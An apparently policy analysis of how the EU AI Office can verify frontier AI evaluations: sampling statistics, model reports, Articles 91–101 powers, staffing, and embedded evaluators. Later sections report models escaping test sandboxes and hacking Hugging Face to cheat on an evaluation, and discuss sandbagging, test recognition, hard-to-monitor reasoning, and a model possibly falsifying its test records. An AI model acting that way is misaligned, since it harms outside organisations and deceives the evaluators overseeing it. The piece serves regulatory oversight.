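Suppose a provider reports that its model solved 680 of 1,000 hacking tasks, or 68%, and that the next risk tier starts at 75%. But in 100 of the failures, the scoring program wrongly rejected a working attack. The true score is 78%, so the model belongs in the higher tier. The AI Office could discover the error by reading the samples, but only if the samples include at least one of those 100 runs.

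The calculation is the same as for repeated attempts at a task. If a fault affects a share *q* of all runs, the chance that *n* random samples include it is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Here *q* is 10%, so five samples have a 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% chance of including the fault. Rarer faults are much harder to find:

| Share of runs with the fault | Chance that five samples include it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
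|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 2% | 10% | 149 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

Five clean samples are therefore not very reassuring. Even if 45% of runs had the fault, five samples would still have a 5% chance of including no faulty runs. A reader who saw one faulty run might also dismiss it as a one-off. If the fault affects 10% of runs, the chance that five samples include at least two faulty ones is only 8%.

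These figures assume that the reader recognises the fault. A blank answer is obvious, but it takes a network expert to see that a rejected attack would have worked. Samples also do little to reveal faults that do not show up in individual runs, such as a set of tasks much easier than real hacking.

The Code lets the AI Office ask for more samples, as long as the evaluation is relevant. The Office could need fewer samples if it chose which runs to request. In the example, faulty runs make up 10% of all runs but 31% of the failures. Eight randomly chosen failures would therefore have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty run, while it would take 29 random samples from the whole test to have the same chance. For a dangerous-capability test, it would usually make sense to start with the failures, because they make the model look safe.

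The AI Office should also ask how the provider drew the samples, because a provider could quietly replace an embarrassing run with a better one. To prevent this, the AI Office could get a numbered list of all runs and choose the samples itself.

Reading many samples is a lot of work. The coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested averaged about 31 tool calls per run, so 149 runs would contain roughly 4,700. AI could help read them, but the AI Office would then have to check that the AI recognises the faults.

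### Public reports before and after the Code

The most detailed comparison of public reports covers three models from spring 2025, shortly before the Commission published the Code. Reed and colleagues examined the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. All three companies have since signed the Code. The reports could not have broken commitments that did not yet exist, but they show how far companies' usual public reporting was from what the Code now requires them to tell the AI Office:

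| Requirement for a Model Report | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All relevant results | Outsiders cannot tell | Outsiders cannot tell | Outsiders cannot tell |
| Description of the tasks | No example questions | No example questions | No example questions |
| Description of elicitation | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| Human baseline for the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
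| Five random samples per evaluation | None public | None public | None public |
| Error bars for the virology test (not expressly required) | No | No | Yes |

Outsiders cannot judge the first row because a public report does not show which tests a company ran but left out. They also cannot know what further details or samples companies may have given the AI Office in confidence.

The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. These ratings are partly subjective, although the researchers discussed them as a group and invited the companies to object.

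OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test. It disclosed that it had used a format with one correct answer per question, but not how this might affect the comparison, and that omission could have misled readers about o3's abilities. The test's makers later recommended a harder format in which models must find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. In the easier format, o3 would have appeared to meet the benchmark condition for a similarly safe or safer model, at least for that test.

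More recent reports show some progress. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI (2026) also keeps a dated list of changes to the model's system card, its public safety report. On 22 September, it noted that it had updated some alignment evaluations, and it added an appendix with the model's results on the new versions. This helps reproducibility because readers can see which version of a test produced which result.

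A week later, OpenAI added information about "dots", always-on agents that use GPT-6 Astra. Under Measure 7.6, a material change in how people use a model or build it into other systems can be a reason to update the Model Report. OpenAI described dots as built on existing capabilities, so it may have concluded that no update was needed. Outsiders cannot tell whether it updated the confidential report or how it justified its decision.

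### How OpenAI says it follows the Code

In July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), an account of how the company follows the EU's rules. The document mentions extensive testing before release, system cards, a network of outside red-teamers and work with the American and British government AI institutes. It does not describe any particular evaluation, so it offers little evidence of whether OpenAI's tests are rigorous.

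OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, is more informative. It is the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI must have under the Code. Some of its wording is looser than the Code's:

| Subject | The Code | OpenAI's public summary |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluators | Must test the model for each systemic risk, unless an exemption applies | OpenAI "may" seek their input |
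| Most capable models | Updated Model Report at least every six months, unless an exception applies | A decision every six months on whether to update |
| Exception for unchanged models | Capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not "materially" changed |
| Harmful manipulation | Provider must evaluate the model and estimate the probability and severity of harm | Approach still at an early stage, with a preference for monitoring after release |

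The third difference could matter if, for example, a model became slightly better at hacking. OpenAI might not consider the change material, but under the Code's wording the exception would not apply, and OpenAI would have to send the AI Office an updated report unless another exception applied.

This does not prove that OpenAI is breaking its commitments. The confidential Framework may be stricter than the summary, and the word "may" could reflect the Code's exemptions from external testing. By signing the Code, OpenAI also committed to the Code's own wording, regardless of how the summary is worded. But if the AI Office finds the same loose wording in the full Framework, it should ask OpenAI to correct it.

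The summary covers elicitation more carefully. OpenAI treats a one-time test result as a minimum, because better tools and techniques may reveal more capability. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Both practices fit the Code's requirement of a safety margin.

### Comparing biological tests across providers

Even complete and accurate reports can be hard to compare. In October 2026, the research organisation GovAI published *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, which found that providers' biological evaluations differ in their methods, baselines and reporting formats.

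OpenAI's middle risk tier for biology concerns how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, while Reflection compared its Beam model with another recent AI model, Kimi K3. A model could be far more helpful than the 2021 tools but no more helpful than Kimi K3, so the AI Office could not use these two results to decide which company's model was more dangerous.

The mix of tests varies as well. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of the biological evaluations in Anthropic's older model reports, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considers only these evaluations easy to compare numerically between companies. They also saturate quickly, so the results that are easiest to compare may be the least informative about the newest models.

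Sudarshan and Righetti's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026) also found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models.

GovAI identified two further gaps. First, evaluations have mostly covered the standard public version of a model, and have less consistently covered trusted access programmes, which give selected users special access. A test of the public version may not show what a vetted biologist could do with fewer restrictions, or what a criminal could do with that biologist's account. Second, there is little visibility into how providers monitor and respond to new biological risks before and after release.

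The report makes nine recommendations, of which five are priorities:

- Evaluate the biological risks of trusted access programmes.
- Set up processes for monitoring, escalating and reporting biological risks after release.
- Report how well safeguards work and how they hold up against attempts at biological misuse.
- Link each capability threshold to a specific response.
- Report biological uplift in a standardised format.

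The last recommendation, a shared format, would help comparisons the most. If OpenAI and Reflection filled in the same form, the AI Office would see at once that their baselines differed but still could not rank the models. Providers would also need at least one baseline in common to make that possible, such as novices with internet access and no AI. GovAI accepts that some of its recommendations depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

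## The AI Office's legal powers to check an evaluation

When a test result in a Model Report looks doubtful, the AI Office will normally first ask the provider about it informally. The European Commission calls these exchanges "technical compliance dialogues" and its "first tool of choice". Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Before that date, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models would then "become mandatory", according to Agence Europe.

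The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change these powers. The European Commission's online version of the Act labels new and amended passages, and Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 have no labels. The Commission had proposed giving the AI Office oversight of AI systems built on general-purpose models, but that concerns which products the Office supervises, not how it can check a model evaluation.

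### Requests for information

Under Article 91 (full text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page), the Commission can request the documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach first. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, what information the provider must supply and by when, and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

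The AI Office could use such a request to get a numbered list of every run in a hacking test, the trajectories it chooses from that list, the scoring program and the results of any tests the provider left out. It could ask a company that has not signed the Code for the same material, although that company, unlike a signatory, has not promised to supply five samples.

The Commission can also fine a provider for a misleading answer to a formal request, even if the test itself was sound. It is less clear whether the same fine applies to a misleading Model Report, which signatories submit under the Code and not in reply to a request. The AI Office can avoid this uncertainty by formally requesting the most important results again.

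But a provider that never tried a larger token budget has no results to hand over, and Article 91 does not mention making it run new tests.

### Access to the model

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself (European Commission, *Article 92*). It may do so to assess compliance if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate the EU-level risks of a model with systemic risk, without having to request information first. In both cases, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's approval.

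The Act itself mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) page. The Commission can request:

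- the model's weights (its parameters)
- the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and potentially more.

These forms of access would let the AI Office deal with several problems that make test results unreliable. Testers with access to the weights can fine-tune the model to stop it refusing requests. Inspecting its internal signals may reveal signs that it recognised a test. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection so that rate limits do not lower the scores. It can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the testers' activity, so that the test questions stay secret.

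The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. The Commission could easily justify asking for a model's weights to investigate sandbagging, but probably not to check the arithmetic in a table of scores. The Regulation does not specify who pays for the computing power, which could become a serious issue if the AI Office wants to run thousands of long attempts at a task.

The AI Office's own evaluations also have sampling error and may have scoring faults. Appendix 3 does not bind the Commission, but a provider facing a fine will look in them for the weaknesses that Appendix 3 is meant to prevent.

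### Independent experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list based on such a call, through public procurement or directly from the Scientific Panel, its official group of AI experts.

When assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. These rules are broader than the Code's definition of an independent evaluator because they also cover ties to the provider's competitors.

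The AI rules on experts' independence are looser than those in some other fields. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) noted that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Under the AI rules, the Commission only has to take past contracts into account. This flexibility is useful while there are few qualified people. The Irish Times (2026) reports that the Commission has already hired outside specialists, including METR, which also assesses models by agreement with their developers. If the Commission wanted METR to carry out an Article 92 evaluation, it would have to decide how much weight to give those agreements.

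Experts must keep business secrets confidential, and the Commission must assess their information security before it appoints them. A provider can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission may end the appointment only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. This standard makes it harder for a provider to delay an evaluation by disputing who runs it.

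### The Scientific Panel

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the Scientific Panel's 60 members, who serve two-year terms with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. According to the Commission, they include Bengio, Samwald and Anderljung, who helped draft the Code, and Brundage, who commented on its second draft. The Panel therefore knows unusually well what the drafters meant by rigour, although the members who helped write the Code may be slow to see its faults.

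The Panel's tasks under Article 68 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) include helping to develop tools and methods for evaluating models, so the Panel could provide some of the technical guidance that the Code leaves out.

The scientific panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk (the European Commission's *Article 90* page has the full wording). The panel could send an alert if it suspected, for instance, that a badly designed test had missed a dangerous hacking ability, but the bad design alone would not be enough.

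At least half of the members plus one, or 31 of the 60, must support an alert. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the AI Office two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers or close the matter.

Members can also ask a provider for information, but a third of the Panel must support the request, and the AI Office can refuse it. If the Office agrees, only the member leading the task and the appointed contributors may see the answer. The rules give members no automatic access to Model Reports. Members might therefore have to base an alert about a poor evaluation on public information, or on whatever the AI Office chooses to share.

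The Panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about self-improving AI systems and incidents in which developers lost control of models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. One question was how the companies had changed their risk assessments because of such incidents. At its regular meeting on 23 November, the Panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations.

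### When does a breach of Appendix 3 break the law?

The AI Office enforces the AI Act, and the Code is not part of the Act. The Commission can therefore fine a provider for a poor evaluation only if the evaluation breaches the Act. The most relevant duty, in Article 55(1)(a), is to evaluate models with state-of-the-art protocols and tools.

A signatory that departs from Appendix 3 can no longer cite the Code as evidence of compliance on that subject. It can presumably still argue that it satisfied Article 55 another way. If the AI Office rejects that argument, the departure is a breach of the Act.

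A company that has not signed the Code starts by explaining how it complies with the AI Act, for example with a gap analysis. It can reject parts of Appendix 3, but it has more to justify with each part it leaves out. Article 55 of the Act is so brief that the AI Office will probably use the Code to interpret it.

Some departures from Appendix 3 would be much easier to treat as breaches of Article 55 than others:

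| Departure from Appendix 3 | Connection with Article 55 | Likely strength of a case |
|---|---|---|
| The provider uses a saturated or outdated test | The Act expressly requires tools that reflect the state of the art | Strong |
| Nobody tries to get around the safeguards | The Act expressly requires adversarial testing | Strong |
| Elicitation is weak or the scoring is faulty | The method arguably falls short of the state of the art, and the provider may misjudge the risk | Strong if it affected the conclusion, weaker if not |
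| The provider appoints no outside evaluators | Article 55 does not mention them, and Recital 114 allows internal testing | Weak |

A signatory that wrongly skips external evaluation has therefore broken its commitment under the Code but may not have broken the law. The European Commission (2025) also plans to take into account that external evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may at first be inconsistent.

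The Code may matter more when the Commission considers fault, because the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent conduct. A signatory has promised to check for under-elicitation, so it can hardly claim that it did not know it should. A non-signatory could more plausibly argue that it reasonably chose another method, but ignorance would be a poor excuse for it too, because the Code has been public since July 2025.

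### Required measures and fines

Article 93 lets the Commission request measures where they are "necessary and appropriate" (European Commission, *Article 93*). It can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Article 55 is missing from this list, so the Commission does not seem to have an express power to make a provider redo a poor evaluation. It could request better records, because Article 53 requires providers to document their testing and its results. It could also request stronger safeguards, but only if its own Article 92 evaluation had raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Article 93 does not set that condition for restricting or recalling a model, but a recall would be unlikely to be appropriate for a minor scoring error.

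The gap may not matter much in practice, because most providers would rather repeat a test than risk a fine or a ban. During a structured dialogue, a provider can also offer to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case.

In urgent cases, the Implementing Regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can, for example, stop a provider from putting a model on the market. There must be a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act.

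Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act, failing to answer an information request properly, refusing access to a model or failing to take a required measure (European Commission, *Article 101*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

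The amount of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The Commission must also take into account commitments made under the Code, and its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat implemented commitments as a possible reason for a lower fine. A provider that signed the Code but ignored Appendix 3 should therefore get little benefit from this.

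Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. Supporting evidence, such as a statistical reanalysis, can go in annexes that do not count towards the limit. The provider can also appoint outside lawyers and technical experts, who can normally see the Commission's evidence without redactions but may not pass it on to the provider. They could therefore look for faults in the Commission's test without revealing its questions to the provider. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

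The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as an information request, restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases. Signatories must keep their evaluation records for at least ten years after release, so the evidence should usually still exist.

### What changed after the consultation

The Commission consulted the public on a draft of the Implementing Regulation from 12 March to 9 April 2026. The draft gave providers at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The final text gives them 21 days.

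The Future of Life Institute supported the draft's broad access powers but wanted several additions. The Commission made two of them, in weaker forms, and left out most of the rest:

| What the Future of Life Institute recommended | What the final Regulation provides |
|---|---|
| Experts declare their interests, and the public can read the declarations | Experts must declare their interests, but the Regulation does not require publication |
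| The Commission must dismiss an expert whose independence is compromised | It may dismiss the expert |
| Experts may not work for a provider for 12 months after their appointment | No such rule |
| The Commission can test the model both with and without safeguards | No express rule |
| The length of an evaluation fits the model's complexity and risk | The Commission sets the time limit for access, with no rule on length |
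| The Commission publishes a summary of its findings | No such duty |

The lack of a rule on model versions without safeguards may matter little. If a provider's employees can use such a version, the Commission can request the same access. If the Commission's testers have the weights, they could probably remove the safeguards themselves.

The lack of a duty to publish is a more serious problem. Uuk argued that without publication, outsiders would struggle to judge how well the Commission enforces the Act. Publication would also help other providers by showing them which methods the AI Office had found inadequate.

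### From a doubtful score to a decision

Suppose a signatory reports that its new model solved 64 of 200 hacking tasks, or 32%, with a budget of 5 million tokens per attempt. The signatory's next risk tier starts at 50%, so it has released the model without that tier's safeguards. The AI Office asks why the token budget is small, and the signatory replies that few customers use more. This answer is inadequate because Appendix 3.2 also requires testers to match what attackers could do.

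The AI Office then sends an Article 91 request for the records of all 136 failures and any runs with larger budgets. The records show that 70 of the failed attempts ended because the model ran out of tokens. They also show that the provider's engineers ran the model on 40 of the tasks with a budget of 20 million tokens, and it solved 19. The provider left this out of the Model Report. The result is worrying but inconclusive, since the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 33% to 63%.

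Because the information is insufficient, the AI Office consults the Board and requests access under Article 92. It asks for the version with the fewest safeguards and for enough capacity to run many attempts at once, and it has the provider switch off logging. The Commission appoints two network security specialists from the Scientific Panel. They give the model 50 million tokens per attempt, and it solves 116 of the 200 tasks, or 58%, with an interval of 51–65%. They read the successful trajectories to check that the model did not cheat.

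The model now appears to belong in the higher tier, but the provider defined that tier itself. To show a serious risk at EU level, the specialists must also explain what the model could do to real, defended networks. If they show such a risk, the Commission can request stronger safeguards under Article 93. The provider could avoid that request by offering the safeguards first and letting the Commission make the offer binding.

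If the provider refuses, the Commission can also open proceedings for a fine. It would have a good case that the provider was at least negligent. AISI had published its findings on larger budgets in March 2026, the provider's own engineers had seen the score rise, and repeating the whole test would have cost about $2,000 at the roughly $10 per attempt that AISI reported. The provider might argue that Article 55 does not mention token budgets and that other companies use similar budgets, but the Commission could still both require the safeguards and impose a fine.

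If the specialists had instead found a score of 34%, the Commission would have no basis in this test for requiring stronger safeguards. It could still argue that the provider had breached Article 55 by using a poor method that happened to give the right answer, but the breach would be much less serious. It would probably be sensible for the Commission to close the matter if the provider promised to test its next model with larger budgets.

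## What the AI Office can check in practice

The AI Office used its formal powers within weeks of getting them, sending its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in the EU, had found the AI Office very cooperative before August. In the requests, the AI Office assumed that providers had worked out which rules applied to them, prepared their documentation, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55, which requires them to evaluate their models.

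In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the AI Office's requests covered subjects including security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Elicitation, sample sizes and scoring were not on this list, though the Article 55 questions may have covered them. A provider can say in one sentence whether outsiders tested its model, but explaining how well they tested it could take hundreds of pages, which someone at the AI Office would have to judge.

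Access to the models themselves has been slower. In September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had released it to selected partners three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). At the rate METR measured in November, the length of the tasks the best models can complete nearly doubles in three months.

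ENISA is separate from the AI Office but supports the Commission department that the AI Office belongs to, so what ENISA learns may reach the people who enforce the AI Act. But to check Anthropic's evaluations, the AI Office would also need the test records and probably a version of the model with few safeguards.

### The models that left their tests

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, escaped a secure test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They did this to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) calls it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems.

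If nobody had noticed, the models' score would have been very weak evidence of the skill OpenAI meant to measure. The break-in was much better evidence of hacking ability, because Hugging Face is a real company, not a practice network. If a model's benchmark score puts it below the tier for attacking well-defended networks, but the model breaks into one during the test, the provider should move it to the higher tier.

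These models cheated to get a higher score. It would be far worse if a model altered its test records to get a lower score, because a regulator who saw only the result would have no reason to question it. Evaluators usually assume that a model acts only inside the test, and the AI Office now has good reason to ask them what evidence supports that assumption.

The AI Office can't rely on random samples to find rare incidents. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking evaluations and found three incidents in which models had escaped and gained access to outside organisations. If each incident was a single run, the five random samples in a Model Report would have had about a 1 in 9,400 chance of including any of them. The provider has to search all its records, and the AI Office has to be able to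 ask for the results.

The European Commission says it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which a model had breached containment, and whether the EU was affected. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient.

Faisal reports that Anthropic attributes its incidents to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, which left the models able to reach the internet. This suggests a drawback to the Code's rule on outside testing. Outsiders make an evaluation more independent, but when two organisations run a test together, each may assume that the other has secured it. Their contract should make one of them responsible for containment, and the AI Office could ask to see that clause.

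According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also wanted information about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This would make it harder for testers to spot cheating or sandbagging. Martino Lena points out that OpenAI itself reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor and the results less reliable, but released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard.

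No formal investigation had opened by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies, though Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings in December or January. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were testing models at the time. Even if the exemption applies, the AI Office could probably question any test results a company used to justify releasing a model.

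### Who does the checking

In late July, Stan reported that the unit responsible for the most capable models had 36 people. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) gave the figure as 38. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit. These counts may include different kinds of staff. Most people in the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so they should be better at judging a hacking test than a virology test.

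The table compares the AI Office with AISI. The British figures and both budgets come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which describes the situation in 2025, so AISI may have changed since.

| | AI Office | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | More than 140 | About 250 |
| Technical staff | Most of the 36 to 40 or so people in the safety unit, plus some elsewhere | About 90 |
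| Budget | €46.5 million | £100 million at the start |
| Who can apply | EU citizens | People of nearly all nationalities, for many technical jobs |
| Power to demand access to a model | Yes | No equivalent law |

AISI has far more people who can run a difficult test than the AI Office does, but it depends on companies' cooperation. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. The AI Office can compel a company to provide a model, but it may struggle to find enough people to test it.

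Pay makes hiring difficult for the AI Office. Transformer found jobs there advertised at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, with little tax, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Hiring also takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. At least two AI Office employees moved to AISI in 2025.

Recruitment can be slow. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, about 20 months later. He will support model testing and evaluation, but also work on innovation and the adoption of AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

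The safety unit and the AI Office's compliance unit have 71 staff between them, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that they need at least 200. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

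The AI Office can also draw on the Scientific Panel and hire outside specialists such as METR. This is probably the quickest way to fill gaps in expertise on subjects such as virology. But Christoph thinks fewer people are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models than work in the AI Office's own unit, and the companies want to hire the same people.

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took roughly 140 working days of staff time. If half of the unit's 36 staff did nothing else for a year, they could complete roughly 28 assessments of that size. Covering each of the four compulsory risks at ten providers would take 40 assessments. The estimate of 28 is optimistic, because a network specialist cannot do a virologist's work and staff also have to read the Model Reports.

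### What each kind of check can settle

The AI Office can read a provider's documents, re-run the provider's test with the materials supplied, or design a new test with deep access to the model. Reading takes the fewest resources and a new test takes by far the most, so the Office doesn't need a METR-sized team for every question. The table lists the criteria from easiest to hardest to check.

| Criterion | From documents | By re-running supplied materials | Only by fresh testing with deep access |
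|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical reporting | Almost everything, because a reader can recalculate error bars from the raw results | Whether scores vary more between runs than reported, because only repetition shows this | Very little, because the calculations do not depend on access to the model |
| Testers' resources and independence | Most of it, because contracts, CVs and invoices show qualifications, working time and financial ties | Nothing, because a rerun does not show who ran the original test or under what pressure | Informal pressure, because contracts do not record it and only interviews inside the company might |
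| Reproducibility | Whether the records are complete, because missing settings and version numbers are easy to spot | Almost everything, because the criterion is about whether others get consistent results | Results from a version the provider has withdrawn, because only the provider can restore it |
| State-of-the-art methods | Whether a method is outdated, because published research shows what better tests exist | Whether a benchmark is saturated, because newer models will get nearly everything right | Whether the provider has a better private method, because outsiders cannot compare tests they have never seen |
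| Scoring and leaked answers | Only obvious faults, because a total score hides answers that the program marked wrongly | Most scoring faults, because testers can submit blank answers and known solutions | Whether the model learned the answers in training, because this may require the training data |
| Safeguards | Whether anyone attacked them and how, because the provider has to describe its tests | Whether the same attacks still fail, because testers can repeat them | Whether new attacks work, because the provider may have trained the model against the old ones |
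| External validity | The differences from real use that the provider admits, because it has to describe the test | Very little, because the same test has the same differences | Whether the result holds elsewhere and whether the model recognised the test, because this takes new environments and perhaps the model's internal signals |
| Completeness of elicitation | Whether the provider left out well-known techniques, because its settings show what it tried | Whether a larger budget raises the score, because testers can change that one setting | Whether retraining or a new scaffold reveals more, because the provider's materials include only what it thought of |

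Suppose a provider reports that its model solved 47% of 150 hacking tasks, with a margin of error of 3 points either way. The standard formula gives a margin of about 8 points for 150 tasks, and a margin of 3 points would need about 1,050 independent tasks. If the documents also show that the model attempted each task seven times, the provider probably counted all 1,050 attempts as separate tasks. The AI Office could find this error in an afternoon without access to the model.

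Elicitation is much harder for the AI Office to check, but documents are still useful. When a provider advertises a coding score, it usually wants its model to look good, and may give it an elaborate scaffold, many attempts and a large token budget. If the same provider tested the model's hacking with a basic scaffold and one attempt, it evidently knew how to get better performance from the model. The AI Office could ask every provider to list its settings for advertised results and safety tests side by side, and to explain any differences.

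To re-run a provider's test, the AI Office needs the test's code and the same version of the model, which may no longer be on the market or may never have been. For instance, a test designed for a model without refusals will give a much lower score on the public version. The AI Office might therefore have to use its formal access powers just to repeat the provider's test.

New tests by the AI Office can reveal weak elicitation more reliably than they can confirm thorough elicitation. If the AI Office's testers score 60% where the provider scored 30%, the provider clearly missed something. A matching score of 30% is harder to interpret, because both teams may have missed the same technique. The provider's engineers normally know the model better than outside testers do, so the AI Office should be careful about treating a similar score as evidence that the provider's elicitation was thorough.

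Random spot checks could help the AI Office use its limited capacity well. If ten providers each released three models a year and assessed each model for the four compulsory risks, they would carry out 120 assessments. The AI Office could choose one in five at random for a fresh test, or about 24 a year. A provider with 12 assessments would then have about a 93% chance of facing at least one fresh test. This should discourage providers from doing poor work on all their assessments, but a provider with only one poor assessment would still have an 80% chance of avoiding a fresh test of it.

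The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others made a similar point about capacity in an open letter to EU leaders, according to Uuk. They argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about matters like evaluation results. They also asked the Commission to follow its information requests with stronger measures where necessary, including its own evaluations.

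### Putting evaluators inside companies

Embedded evaluation is one way to get the access that the hardest checks require. Independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. They can see its internal models, systems and documents and talk to its staff. The AI Office plans an online workshop on the subject in January 2027, according to the European Commission.

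Embedding an evaluator in the company would help most with elicitation and scoring. The evaluator could find out which scaffold the company's own researchers prefer, search every run for signs of cheating, and learn of tests missing from the Model Report. Engineers may also mention doubts in conversation that they would not put in a document for a regulator.

Much remains unsettled. In its workshop questions for experts, the AI Office asks what access evaluators should get, how long they should stay, and who should decide whether they can widen an investigation. It also asks when a company may delay or redact a report. This matters because companies can redact heavily, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

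Evaluators who spend months inside a company may come to share its views. The AI Office suggests discussing cooling-off periods, which would make evaluators wait before taking a job at the company, and rotation, which would replace them periodically. Both would reduce the problem, but rotation would also remove evaluators just as they had learned how the company works.

Embedded evaluators are also more useful for some risks than others. They are well placed to see whether AI is speeding up a company's research or whether the company's models disobey instructions. They could learn much less from an office in San Francisco about whether a model is changing the opinions of European voters. A permanent team of evaluators might also be a serious burden for a company with few staff.

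The workshop will not itself create a duty to host embedded evaluation teams. Appendix 3 requires access appropriate to an evaluation, and the AI Office could argue that answering some questions requires evaluators on site. But it would be hard to argue that the current Code requires embedded teams in general. For now, companies can largely decide whether to invite these teams and on what terms.

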